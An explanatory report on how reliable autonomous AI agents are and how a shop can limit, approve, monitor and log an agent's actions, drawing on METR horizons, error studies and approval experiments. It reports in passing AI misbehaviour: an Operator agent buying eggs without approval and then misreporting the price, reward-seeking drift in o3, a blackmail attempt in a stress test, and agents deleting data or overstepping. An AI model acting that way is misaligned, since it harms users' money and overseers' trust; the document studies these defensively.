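The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can run unattended. On tasks they can complete, agents are usually several times faster than people.

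Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fits METR's early data fairly well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which behaves like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. The rule also puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier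 mistakes.

The fit was worse for GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 44 minutes. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one parameter to the curve:

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/T_{50})^k}$$

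If $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

The difference matters most when a user needs high reliability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from that figure, the two curves give very different answers:

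| Required success rate | Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | Falling failure rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic. Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR publishes no 99% figure, partly because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A shop that wants its agent to get 99 refunds in 100 right therefore has to test it on refunds.

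Even the 50% figures have become hard to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is this wide because the test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the recorded human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth trend is more robust, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

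METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

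### Where independence fails

In METR's data, some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, a difference the compounding formula leaves out because it treats every step as equally risky. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again would help.

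Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, and there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. About 63% of ten-step tasks succeed, and 47% of twenty-step tasks. So 37% of runs seem to fail in the first ten steps, and only 25% of the remaining runs in the next ten. Neither per-step failure rate has changed, but most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks.

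Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life essay. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like Hamilton's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. Zhao finds no sign of a falling rate in METR's data, and some evidence of a rising rate for the five strongest models in one of the two data releases. This interpretation assumes, among other things, that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

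Zhao tested this assumption with a chain of simple arithmetic. Starting from a given number, the model had to multiply by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in another at each step. Each problem came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

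Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. For Qwen3-8B, the extra material was only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. These were arithmetic puzzles on two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the results show that multiplying a 99% per-step success rate over 100 steps can overestimate reliability if the 99% was measured on short tasks.

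One error can also lead to others. Once Run B has recorded a credit for a cracked kettle, that record is part of the context for every later choice, and nothing marks it as a mistake. Zhao's results don't measure this effect, because the counting stops at the first error. Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5 come closer to measuring it, since fresh copies were less likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one. But this evidence comes from one incident, and the fresh copies' contexts lacked other things besides the model's earlier reasoning.

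A more general test would change one correct result in a saved context to a wrong one, then compare how often the agent fails with each version on later steps that don't use that result. If it fails more often with the wrong result, the error itself is making the agent less reliable. Starting a new session from a checked summary would then help more than asking the agent to try harder in the old one.

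### Inconsistent failures and consistent ones

An agent can fail because it reliably does the wrong thing, or because it does something different each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* asks which kind of failure will dominate as models become more capable and take on longer tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

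Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent.

For a pass-or-fail task on which an agent succeeds with probability $p$, using squared error, the division is

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

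The steady and erratic agents from the earlier comparison both fail 20% of the time. The erratic one succeeds four times in five on every task. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%. The steady one always fails the same two tasks in ten, so its incoherence is zero.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question, unless noted otherwise, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these tests, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

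Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the *same* question. Attempts longer than that question's median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. This is better evidence that longer attempts are associated with more inconsistent failures, but it doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, because a model may write more when its reasoning is already confused.

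The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their consistency stayed flat or got worse, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

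Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are several reasons to be careful with that conclusion:

- Incoherence is a share, so it can rise while everything improves. A model with 10 points of bias and 10 of variance is 50% incoherent. If it improves to 1 point of bias and 4 of variance, it becomes 80% incoherent but makes a quarter as many errors.
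- The analysis assumes that the answer key contains no noise. If the key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer appears to be consistently wrong.
- Most of the tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals were not meaningfully wrong for them. They warn that where the training goal is badly specified, bias could come to dominate as models improve.
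- The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper doesn't test why incoherence rises.

The third point is the most serious for agents. The o3 experiments described earlier found such a systematic pull, toward whatever the grader rewards, and it grew during training. This is compatible with the other result, which concerns tasks with a sound target, because the o3 experiments concern cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. But together the two results make it hard to predict that random accidents will be the main problem.

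The distinction does help in choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average actions, because the first one has already changed the world, but it can average proposals. If the erratic agent proposed a decision five times and the scaffold carried out only the majority choice, its success rate would rise from 80% to 94%, assuming independent proposals and a single right answer. Voting wouldn't prevent the late store credits, because all five proposals would be for a credit.

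### When nobody reads the output first

A person who asks a chatbot about a shop's refund policy and gets a strange answer can ignore it or ask again, and loses only a minute. When the model instead outputs a tool call to issue a refund, the scaffold carries it out as long as the call is valid, even if the amount is wrong.

To see how much an employee's review contributes, suppose the agent handles 2,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If employees read its drafts and catch 19 in 20 mistakes, one wrong refund a month reaches a customer. If the agent pays refunds directly, with the same accuracy, 20 do.

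Reading drafts also prevents some later errors. If an employee rejects a draft that proposes a credit, the credit never enters the database, where the next run could find it. An employee who sees the agent propose a refund for one cracked kettle and a two-day wait for another may notice the inconsistency, which neither customer can see.

### Many runs at high speed

Rare faults become routine when an agent runs often enough. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 independent runs has a

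$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs it is practically certain to appear, and the shop should expect about ten cases. An agent that looked flawless in 100 trial runs could easily produce one wrong refund a day at a shop with 1,000 cases a day.

The calculation assumes that faults strike at random. Consistent mistakes arrive in clusters, because every copy of the agent has the same model and the same instructions. If one employee misreads the refund policy, colleagues go on applying it correctly. If the agent has the wrong rule, it applies that rule to every customer until somebody notices:

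$$\text{loss} = \text{cases per hour} \times \text{share affected} \times \text{cost per case} \times \text{hours until noticed}$$

Suppose the agent handles 100 cases an hour, 2% of them are late claims, and each undeserved credit costs $60. After 40 hours, the shop has given away $4,800. An employee with the same misunderstanding who handled ten cases an hour would have given away $480.

Speed also makes an off switch less useful, because an action like the September deletion can finish before anyone starts reading the log.

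### Credentials and connected systems

An agent's error rate determines how often things go wrong, but the worst case depends on what the agent can access. If a shop's agent can only issue refunds of up to $100 on existing orders, the possible loss is limited. If the shop gives the agent the main key to its payment account, the shop could lose the whole balance, even if the agent only ever needs to issue small refunds.

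It is easy to overestimate how much protection a limit on single actions gives. With 3,000 recent orders in the database, an agent stuck in a loop could pay out $300,000 without exceeding $100 on any one refund. Preventing that would require a limit on the total amount refunded.

An agent's reach also includes what it can find, such as a stray credential or a directory junction that leads from a disposable folder to a live project. Tools that look safe separately may not be safe together. For example, an agent that can read customers' addresses and send email could disclose those addresses.

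For this reason, a very low error rate isn't enough to show that an agent is safe to run unsupervised. A 1% chance of losing $100 costs $1 per run on average, while a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million costs $100 per run, and a small business might not survive the first loss.

### Agents that act on one another's output

Suppose the refund agent writes "damage confirmed" in the case notes because the customer described a crack, although nobody has seen a photo. A second agent, which approves refunds, treats the note as evidence. A third counts confirmed breakages and stops ordering from the supplier. Each agent has handled its input sensibly, but the decision to stop ordering is based partly on a claim nobody checked.

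Adding a second agent to check the first reduces errors, but often by less than expected. If the refund agent is wrong in 2% of cases and the checker misses one error in ten, errors get through in 0.2% of cases. But suppose both agents run on the same model, and half of the errors come from a misunderstanding they share. The checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so errors get through in 1.1% of cases. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a checker from another company may not solve this.

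Agents can also push each other toward extremes. Researchers at SIPRI imagine two states that use agents for cyberattack and cyberdefense. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, the defending agent learns that striking back works better than waiting, and each gives the other a reason to escalate. The researchers also imagine agents that jointly run a laboratory and release a pathogen because they fail to coordinate on safety rules. In both scenarios, each agent could have passed tests run on it alone.

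These are scenarios, and the essay includes no measured error rates. One of its examples of unexpected behavior, Claude's attempt to blackmail company officials in a stress test, involved a single agent, so it provides little evidence about interaction. The flash crash of 2010 is better evidence of damage caused by interaction. SIPRI also rightly points out that developers mostly test their own agents alone, so nobody routinely looks for problems between agents from different companies.

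### What better models can and cannot fix

The strongest argument for autonomy is that agents are improving quickly and the people they replace make mistakes too. In METR's early data, as Ord reads it, skilled people succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. An employee who copies refund amounts from one screen to another will sometimes type $600 instead of $60, while an agent that takes the amount directly from the order record avoids that error. Requiring approval can also add mistakes, such as when a tired employee rejects a valid claim. If the agent is more accurate than the person and the person catches few of its errors, removing the person from the process can reduce the total number of mistakes.

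As models have become more capable, they have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of the models they tested. They think this is probably because the models get better at backtracking and correcting themselves. The increasing length of the tasks agents can complete also suggests better recovery, since an agent could hardly finish a task of many hours if any single mistake made it fail.

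Progress on real work is less even. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those extrapolated horizons, and it cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to infer an agent's reliability in a business from its benchmark horizon.

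Greater capability helps most with compounding. If a new model halves the error rate or doubles the share of errors it repairs, long tasks benefit more than short ones. Greater capability also weakens the feedback in the loop, because an agent that detects the second kettle can stop a small difference from growing. It helps less with the missing check. A better model leaves fewer mistakes for a reader to catch, but those that remain are likely to be ones the model fails to detect.

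Handling more cases can cancel the gain from a lower fault rate. If the rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and the shop responds by sending the agent ten times as many cases, it gets the same number of faults. Problems between agents may also persist, because making each agent better at its own job doesn't make their goals compatible.

An agent's reach does not shrink as it becomes more capable, and may grow, because people give more access to an agent they trust. A more capable agent can also do more with the same credentials. The shop can reduce the worst-case damage only by changing what the agent can access or by requiring a person's approval before it acts.

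## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The shop can decide separately for each type of action whether the refund agent needs an employee's approval, since looking up an order and paying out $5,000 carry very different risks. If an employee had to approve everything, the shop would save little by having an agent, but without any approvals, one bad run could empty the payment account.

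### Four questions about each action

The decision depends on whether the shop can undo the action, how far its effects reach, how often the agent gets it wrong, and whether a reviewer could recognize a mistake.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on how soon somebody notices it. Before adding safeguards to Operator, a 2025 agent that used websites on a person's behalf, OpenAI tested it on 100 everyday tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes, of which 8 took only minutes to reverse. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Correcting the reminder only helps if somebody does it before the dose is missed.

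Some actions affect people who never dealt with the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cyber security agency, cites a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes for its user. To get a place in a class, it removed another customer from the waiting list, and it could not reverse the change. In the shop, a refund affects one order, while an edit to the refund policy would affect every customer.

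Measuring the error rate requires repeated tests of each type of action, because an agent that nearly always finds the right customer order may still be poor at judging who deserves a credit.

A reviewer can help only if they can see the mistake. An employee can compare a refund with the price of the order in seconds, but can't tell from the same screen whether a kettle cracked in the post or in the customer's kitchen. In that case, asking the customer for a photo would help more than asking an employee for approval.

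The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how a company called Dayos used similar questions for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, though someone audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which looks doubtful because changing the password back doesn't undo an impostor's access to anything they read in the meantime.

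For the shop, the four questions might produce these tiers:

| Tier | Actions in the shop |
|---|---|
| Act freely | Look up the customer's order, read the refund policy, put a case in the queue |
| Act and report | Refund up to $100 to the card that paid, and add the refund to a list for employees |
| Ask first | Refund more than $100, or give a business customer a $5,000 credit |
| Never | Delete order records, change a customer's bank details, alter its own permissions |

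Reports are useful only if somebody reads them. If the agent makes 2,000 refunds a month and gets 20 of them wrong, an employee who checks 100 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. That is enough to reveal a recurring fault within a few months, but the employee will miss most individual mistakes.

### What a review is worth

Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, each mistake costs the shop the full amount, and a review takes $2 of an employee's time. A $40 refund has an expected loss of $0.40, so reviewing it would cost five times what even a perfect reviewer could save. A $5,000 credit has an expected loss of $50. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would save $40 of that, or $38 after the cost of the review.

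In general, a review pays for itself when

$$e \times c \times L > r$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $c$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches, $L$ is the loss from a mistake and $r$ is the cost of a review. With these numbers, the break-even amount is

$$L = \frac{r}{e \times c} = \frac{2}{0.01 \times 0.8} = \$250$$

Reviewing all 2,000 refunds in a month, at $40 each, would cost $4,000 and prevent $640 in losses.

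The shop set its line at $100 instead of $250 because the error rate is only an estimate. If the true rate were 2.5%, reviews would break even at $100. The shop could raise the line after more testing. The formula leaves out the time customers spend waiting for an answer and the valid claims that a reviewer rejects by mistake, both of which are reasons to review less.

### Rare and severe harms

The same formula works badly for disasters. Suppose a cleanup command has a one-in-a-million chance of erasing the shop's order database, which would cost the shop $1 million. The expected loss is $1, so a $2 review appears wasteful.

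One problem is that nobody can know the chance is one in a million. After 299 test runs without a failure, the true rate could still be close to 1%, which would put the expected loss near $10,000. The shop also might not survive the full loss even once, however small the average. And some harms have no sensible price, such as sending a customer's new address to someone she moved to get away from.

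For actions like these, the shop should start from the worst plausible result, however unlikely it seems. Approval may not be enough, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors still misses one in five. If the refund agent has no reason to delete records, removing its ability to do so is cheaper and safer than asking an employee to watch for deletions. Similarly, under the draft standard for banks by Hsu and colleagues, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement can't get a reliability profile, however good its average performance.

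### Limits in code and instructions in prompts

The shop could write "ask an employee before any refund over $100" in the agent's instructions, or it could program the refund tool to reject any refund over $100 that an employee hasn't approved. The instruction only makes the model more likely to ask, while the tool checks every refund request.

OpenAI trained its Operator model to ask the user before finishing an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If each case were independent, the chance that it would ask before every one of ten purchases would be $0.92^{10}$, or about 43%. OpenAI also wanted Operator to refuse some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions, and in a separate test it refused 94% of them.

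The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) shows what the missing 8% could mean. In February 2025, columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery services for it, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to another service, Instacart, while Fowler was away from his computer. It bought a dozen there for $13.19 and added a tip and fees that brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator then reported the price as $19.68.

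OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator that May, so the 92% is weak evidence of how often current agents ask for approval. Even at a higher rate, an agent would sometimes fail to ask. Fowler's task only required looking at prices, and Operator could not have paid without a saved card, whether or not it asked.

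IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is to enforce approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Hsu and colleagues want banks' agent platforms to make forbidden actions "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

Code enforces only the limits somebody thought to write, so a $100 limit on refunds doesn't restrict store credits. Instructions are still the only practical way to express some rules, such as escalating a case when the customer seems distressed. The shop needs both code and instructions, but it shouldn't rely on an instruction to prevent a loss it can't afford.

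### Building the limits

The limits on the agent's credentials matter most, because they apply even when the agent bypasses the refund tool by writing its own script. The shop should give the agent a key that can refund existing orders and do nothing else with the payment account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends credentials that expire when a job is finished, and separate short-lived ones for high-impact actions. An agent that later finds an expired key in an old file can't use it.

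Test and live systems need different credentials too. If the agent in the July database incident had held credentials that worked only on a test copy, its command would have failed.

The refund tool can then check the details of each call before it pays:

1. The order belongs to the customer who is logged in, and it arrived within the last 30 days.
2. The amount is no more than the price, minus anything the shop has already refunded or credited.
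3. The money goes back to the card that paid.
4. The payment keeps the day's total under a fixed cap.
5. If the amount is over $100, an employee has approved this exact order, amount and destination.

The tool must take these facts from the shop's own records, because the agent's account of them may be wrong. It also has to check and record each payment as a single step. Otherwise two runs could check the same order at the same time, both find no earlier refund, and both pay $60. Each approval must apply only to the exact details of the payment, so that an employee's approval of $160 can't be used to release $1,600.

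With the same checks on store credits, the agent could no longer give every late customer a full credit or credit the four-month-old kettle by mistake. However, none of these checks can establish that a kettle is cracked.

The cap limits losses if every other safeguard fails. The shop issues 2,000 refunds of $40 a month, or about $2,700 a day on average. A daily cap of $4,000 allows for a busy day but stops an agent in a loop long before it could refund all 3,000 recent orders. After a bad shipment, some customers with valid claims would have to wait until an employee raised the cap.

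The shop also needs a way to stop the agent. Typing "stop" into the conversation only adds text to the context, and the model may not receive it until a running script has finished. A proper stop control works outside the agent by canceling its credentials and rejecting any queued calls. The Government of Canada's guide calls for such an external control. In the guide's service-agent example, an attempt to close a ticket also pauses the agent automatically, so a person doesn't have to stop it in time.

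### How people approve in practice

The 80% catch rate in the shop's arithmetic assumes that reviewers pay attention. Some of the best data on whether they do comes from Claude Code, which for a long time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

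An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

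Reviewers like these would change the shop's calculation considerably:

| Share of errors caught | Saved on a $5,000 credit | Amount at which a $2 review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as assumed above | $40.00 | $250 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | $6.80 | $1,471 |
| 5%, testers after 50 or more requests | $2.50 | $4,000 |

Reviewing $40 payments wastes money, and if the decline within a session holds for refunds, reviewing them also makes the employee less likely to notice a mistake in the $5,000 credit that comes later.

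The testers may have been less careful than the shop's employees would be, because they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Their task was also harder, since judging a technical command takes more skill than comparing two prices. The shop can measure how often its employees catch errors by occasionally adding a fake request with a known error, such as a $600 refund on a $60 kettle, and blocking the payment whatever the employee decides.

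People also turn approval requests off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users gradually approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may have been changing a default they didn't like.

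Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something seemed wrong. That can work well for a forty-minute programming task, but a refund is over in a second, too fast for anyone to step in.

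Anthropic uses another model to do most of the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for most individual users and small teams, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to allow something dangerous. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

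In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

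Anthropic was testing its own product. The classifier did somewhat worse on an earlier set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the later experiment still got through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent also receives a message telling it not to work around the block, but this is only an instruction in a prompt.

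Improving approval requests may help people as much as reducing their number. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them and 3% of single permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't directly measure attention, but it shows that the same users don't approve everything. Hsu and colleagues specify that an approver should see the particular resource an action will affect. An employee who sees only "Allow issue_refund?" can't tell that the refund is wrong, but the mistake is obvious in "Refund $600 on order A173, price $60?"

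### What official guidance requires

Canada's guide, Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from the cyber agencies all call for human approval of important actions, but they differ on which actions need it. None of them is a law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

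| | Canada | Singapore | Cyber agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Federal departments | Any organization deploying agents | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
| Suitable tasks | Narrow and well defined, starting with low-risk internal work | Depends on an assessment of likelihood and impact | Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| When a person approves | Before any change to a system, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the change is trivially reversible | At significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions | Before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records |
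| Keeping reviewers effective | Plan for fatigue and pay for enough oversight | Audit the oversight, and track response times and how often people overrule the agent | Regularly test whether the agent can get past human review |

Whether the $40 refund needs approval depends on which guidance the shop follows. Under Canada's rule it would need a review, because it changes the payment system and the shop can't easily get the money back, even though the expected loss is only 40 cents. A small store credit might not need one, since an employee can cancel it until the customer spends it. Singapore's framework describes two arrangements, one requiring a person's approval for every payment and one only for payments above a set amount, and leaves the choice to the organization. The cyber agencies' guidance would probably allow the refund without approval if the shop had classified it as low-impact.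 The $5,000 credit would need approval under Canada's rule and the cyber agencies' guidance, and almost certainly under any sensible reading of Singapore's framework.

Canada's stricter rule makes sense for a government, whose clients can't switch to another provider when an agent wrongly cuts off a payment. It also produces the most approval requests, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that many requests in a row make each review less useful. Departments that follow the rule will need to limit how many changes their agents can make, which the guide encourages by recommending read-only access by default.

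The cyber agencies also say that designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. Auto mode does not fit this requirement neatly, because people wrote its rules but a model applies them and so determines which actions a person sees. The shop can avoid this problem by keeping the $100 threshold in ordinary code and using a classifier only to send additional cases to an employee, never to exempt a large payment from review.

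## Recording what an agent did

An employee spends a few seconds approving a large refund proposed by an agent. If the customer complains two months later, the shop has to find out what the agent proposed, what the employee saw, and whether the money went out once or twice. Asking the agent won't help, because a new run starts without the earlier run's context. The shop needs a decision log, a record of what the model received, what it chose, what reasons it gave and what happened next.

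### What the log has to contain

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole trajectory, because the final answer often doesn't show where runs began to differ. The table follows their list and adds the version, the settings and the employees' approvals.

| Item | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The full context the model received | Did the agent have this year's refund policy and the supervisor's latest instruction? |
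| Model version, scaffold version and settings | Did the agent change, or did the customers? |
| The model's output, including its stated reasoning | What did the model produce before any other program interpreted it? |
| The parsed action and its arguments | Which order and amount did the scaffold take from that output? |
| Checks passed and failed | Did the $100 limit stop this payment, or did nothing test it? |
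| Approvals, with names, times and the text on the screen | Who agreed to the refund, and what did they know? |
| Every retry | Could the shop have paid twice? |
| The tool's result | Did the agent have wrong facts, or did it misuse right ones? |
| The state before and after | What changed, and what would an employee have to put back? |

The model's output can differ from the action the scaffold parses from it. Suppose the model writes an amount as "180,00", with a decimal comma as in much of Europe, and the scaffold drops the comma and reads 18,000. If the log holds only the parsed action, the model appears to have written 18,000, and an engineer may waste a day looking for the fault in the model's instructions instead of the scaffold.

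The agent's stated reasoning is worth keeping even though it may not be the real cause of the action. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which the log should mark as a summary.

Version numbers for the model and the scaffold don't fully identify the agent. In their draft for banks, Hsu and colleagues also want a record of the agent's tools, its credentials and role, the environment it runs in, the person accountable for it, and when that configuration was in force. An agent with read-only credentials on a test system poses a different risk from the same agent with live credentials.

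### One refund, written out

A café owner reports that all three kettles on order A181 arrived cracked, and asks for the $180 back. The agent looks up the order, searches the shop's policies and then proposes a refund. A complete entry for that third step could look like this:

```
run, step          R-5521, step 3
agent              refund agent, release 12 (owner: head of customer service)
credential         refunds on existing orders only
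started            12 Nov 2026, 10:04:11
context            6,480 tokens, saved in full as C-5521-3
                   includes: instructions v9, order lookup result,
                   refund policy dated 2025
model              requested "model-a", answered by "model-a-2026-09-30"
settings           temperature 1, seed 48213
stated reasoning   "All three cracked. Delivered 6 days ago, inside the
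                   limit. Refund in full."
output             tool call, saved word for word as O-5521-3
parsed action      issue_refund: order A181, $180.00, original card
checks             order belongs to customer       pass
                   delivered within 30 days        pass
                   no more than unrefunded price   pass
                   daily cap                       pass
                   over $100                       hold for approval
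approval           shown: "Refund $180 on order A181, price $180?"
                   asked 10:04:13, approved 10:31:40 by D. Marsh
attempt 1          10:31:41, no reply from payment service in 30 seconds
attempt 2          10:32:12, same payment key, "refund issued", ref. P-88310
state before       A181: paid $180, refunded $0
state after        A181: paid $180, refunded $180
previous entry     fingerprint 71be...
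this entry         fingerprint e03a...
```

A log of final answers would have recorded only "Your $180 refund is on its way." That is true, but it doesn't show that the agent attempted the payment twice. The first attempt got no reply, which could mean that the payment failed or that only the reply was lost. The second attempt used the same payment key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request, and the state recorded afterwards confirms a single refund. If the café owner ever reports receiving $360, the shop can check the record of both attempts and the final state.

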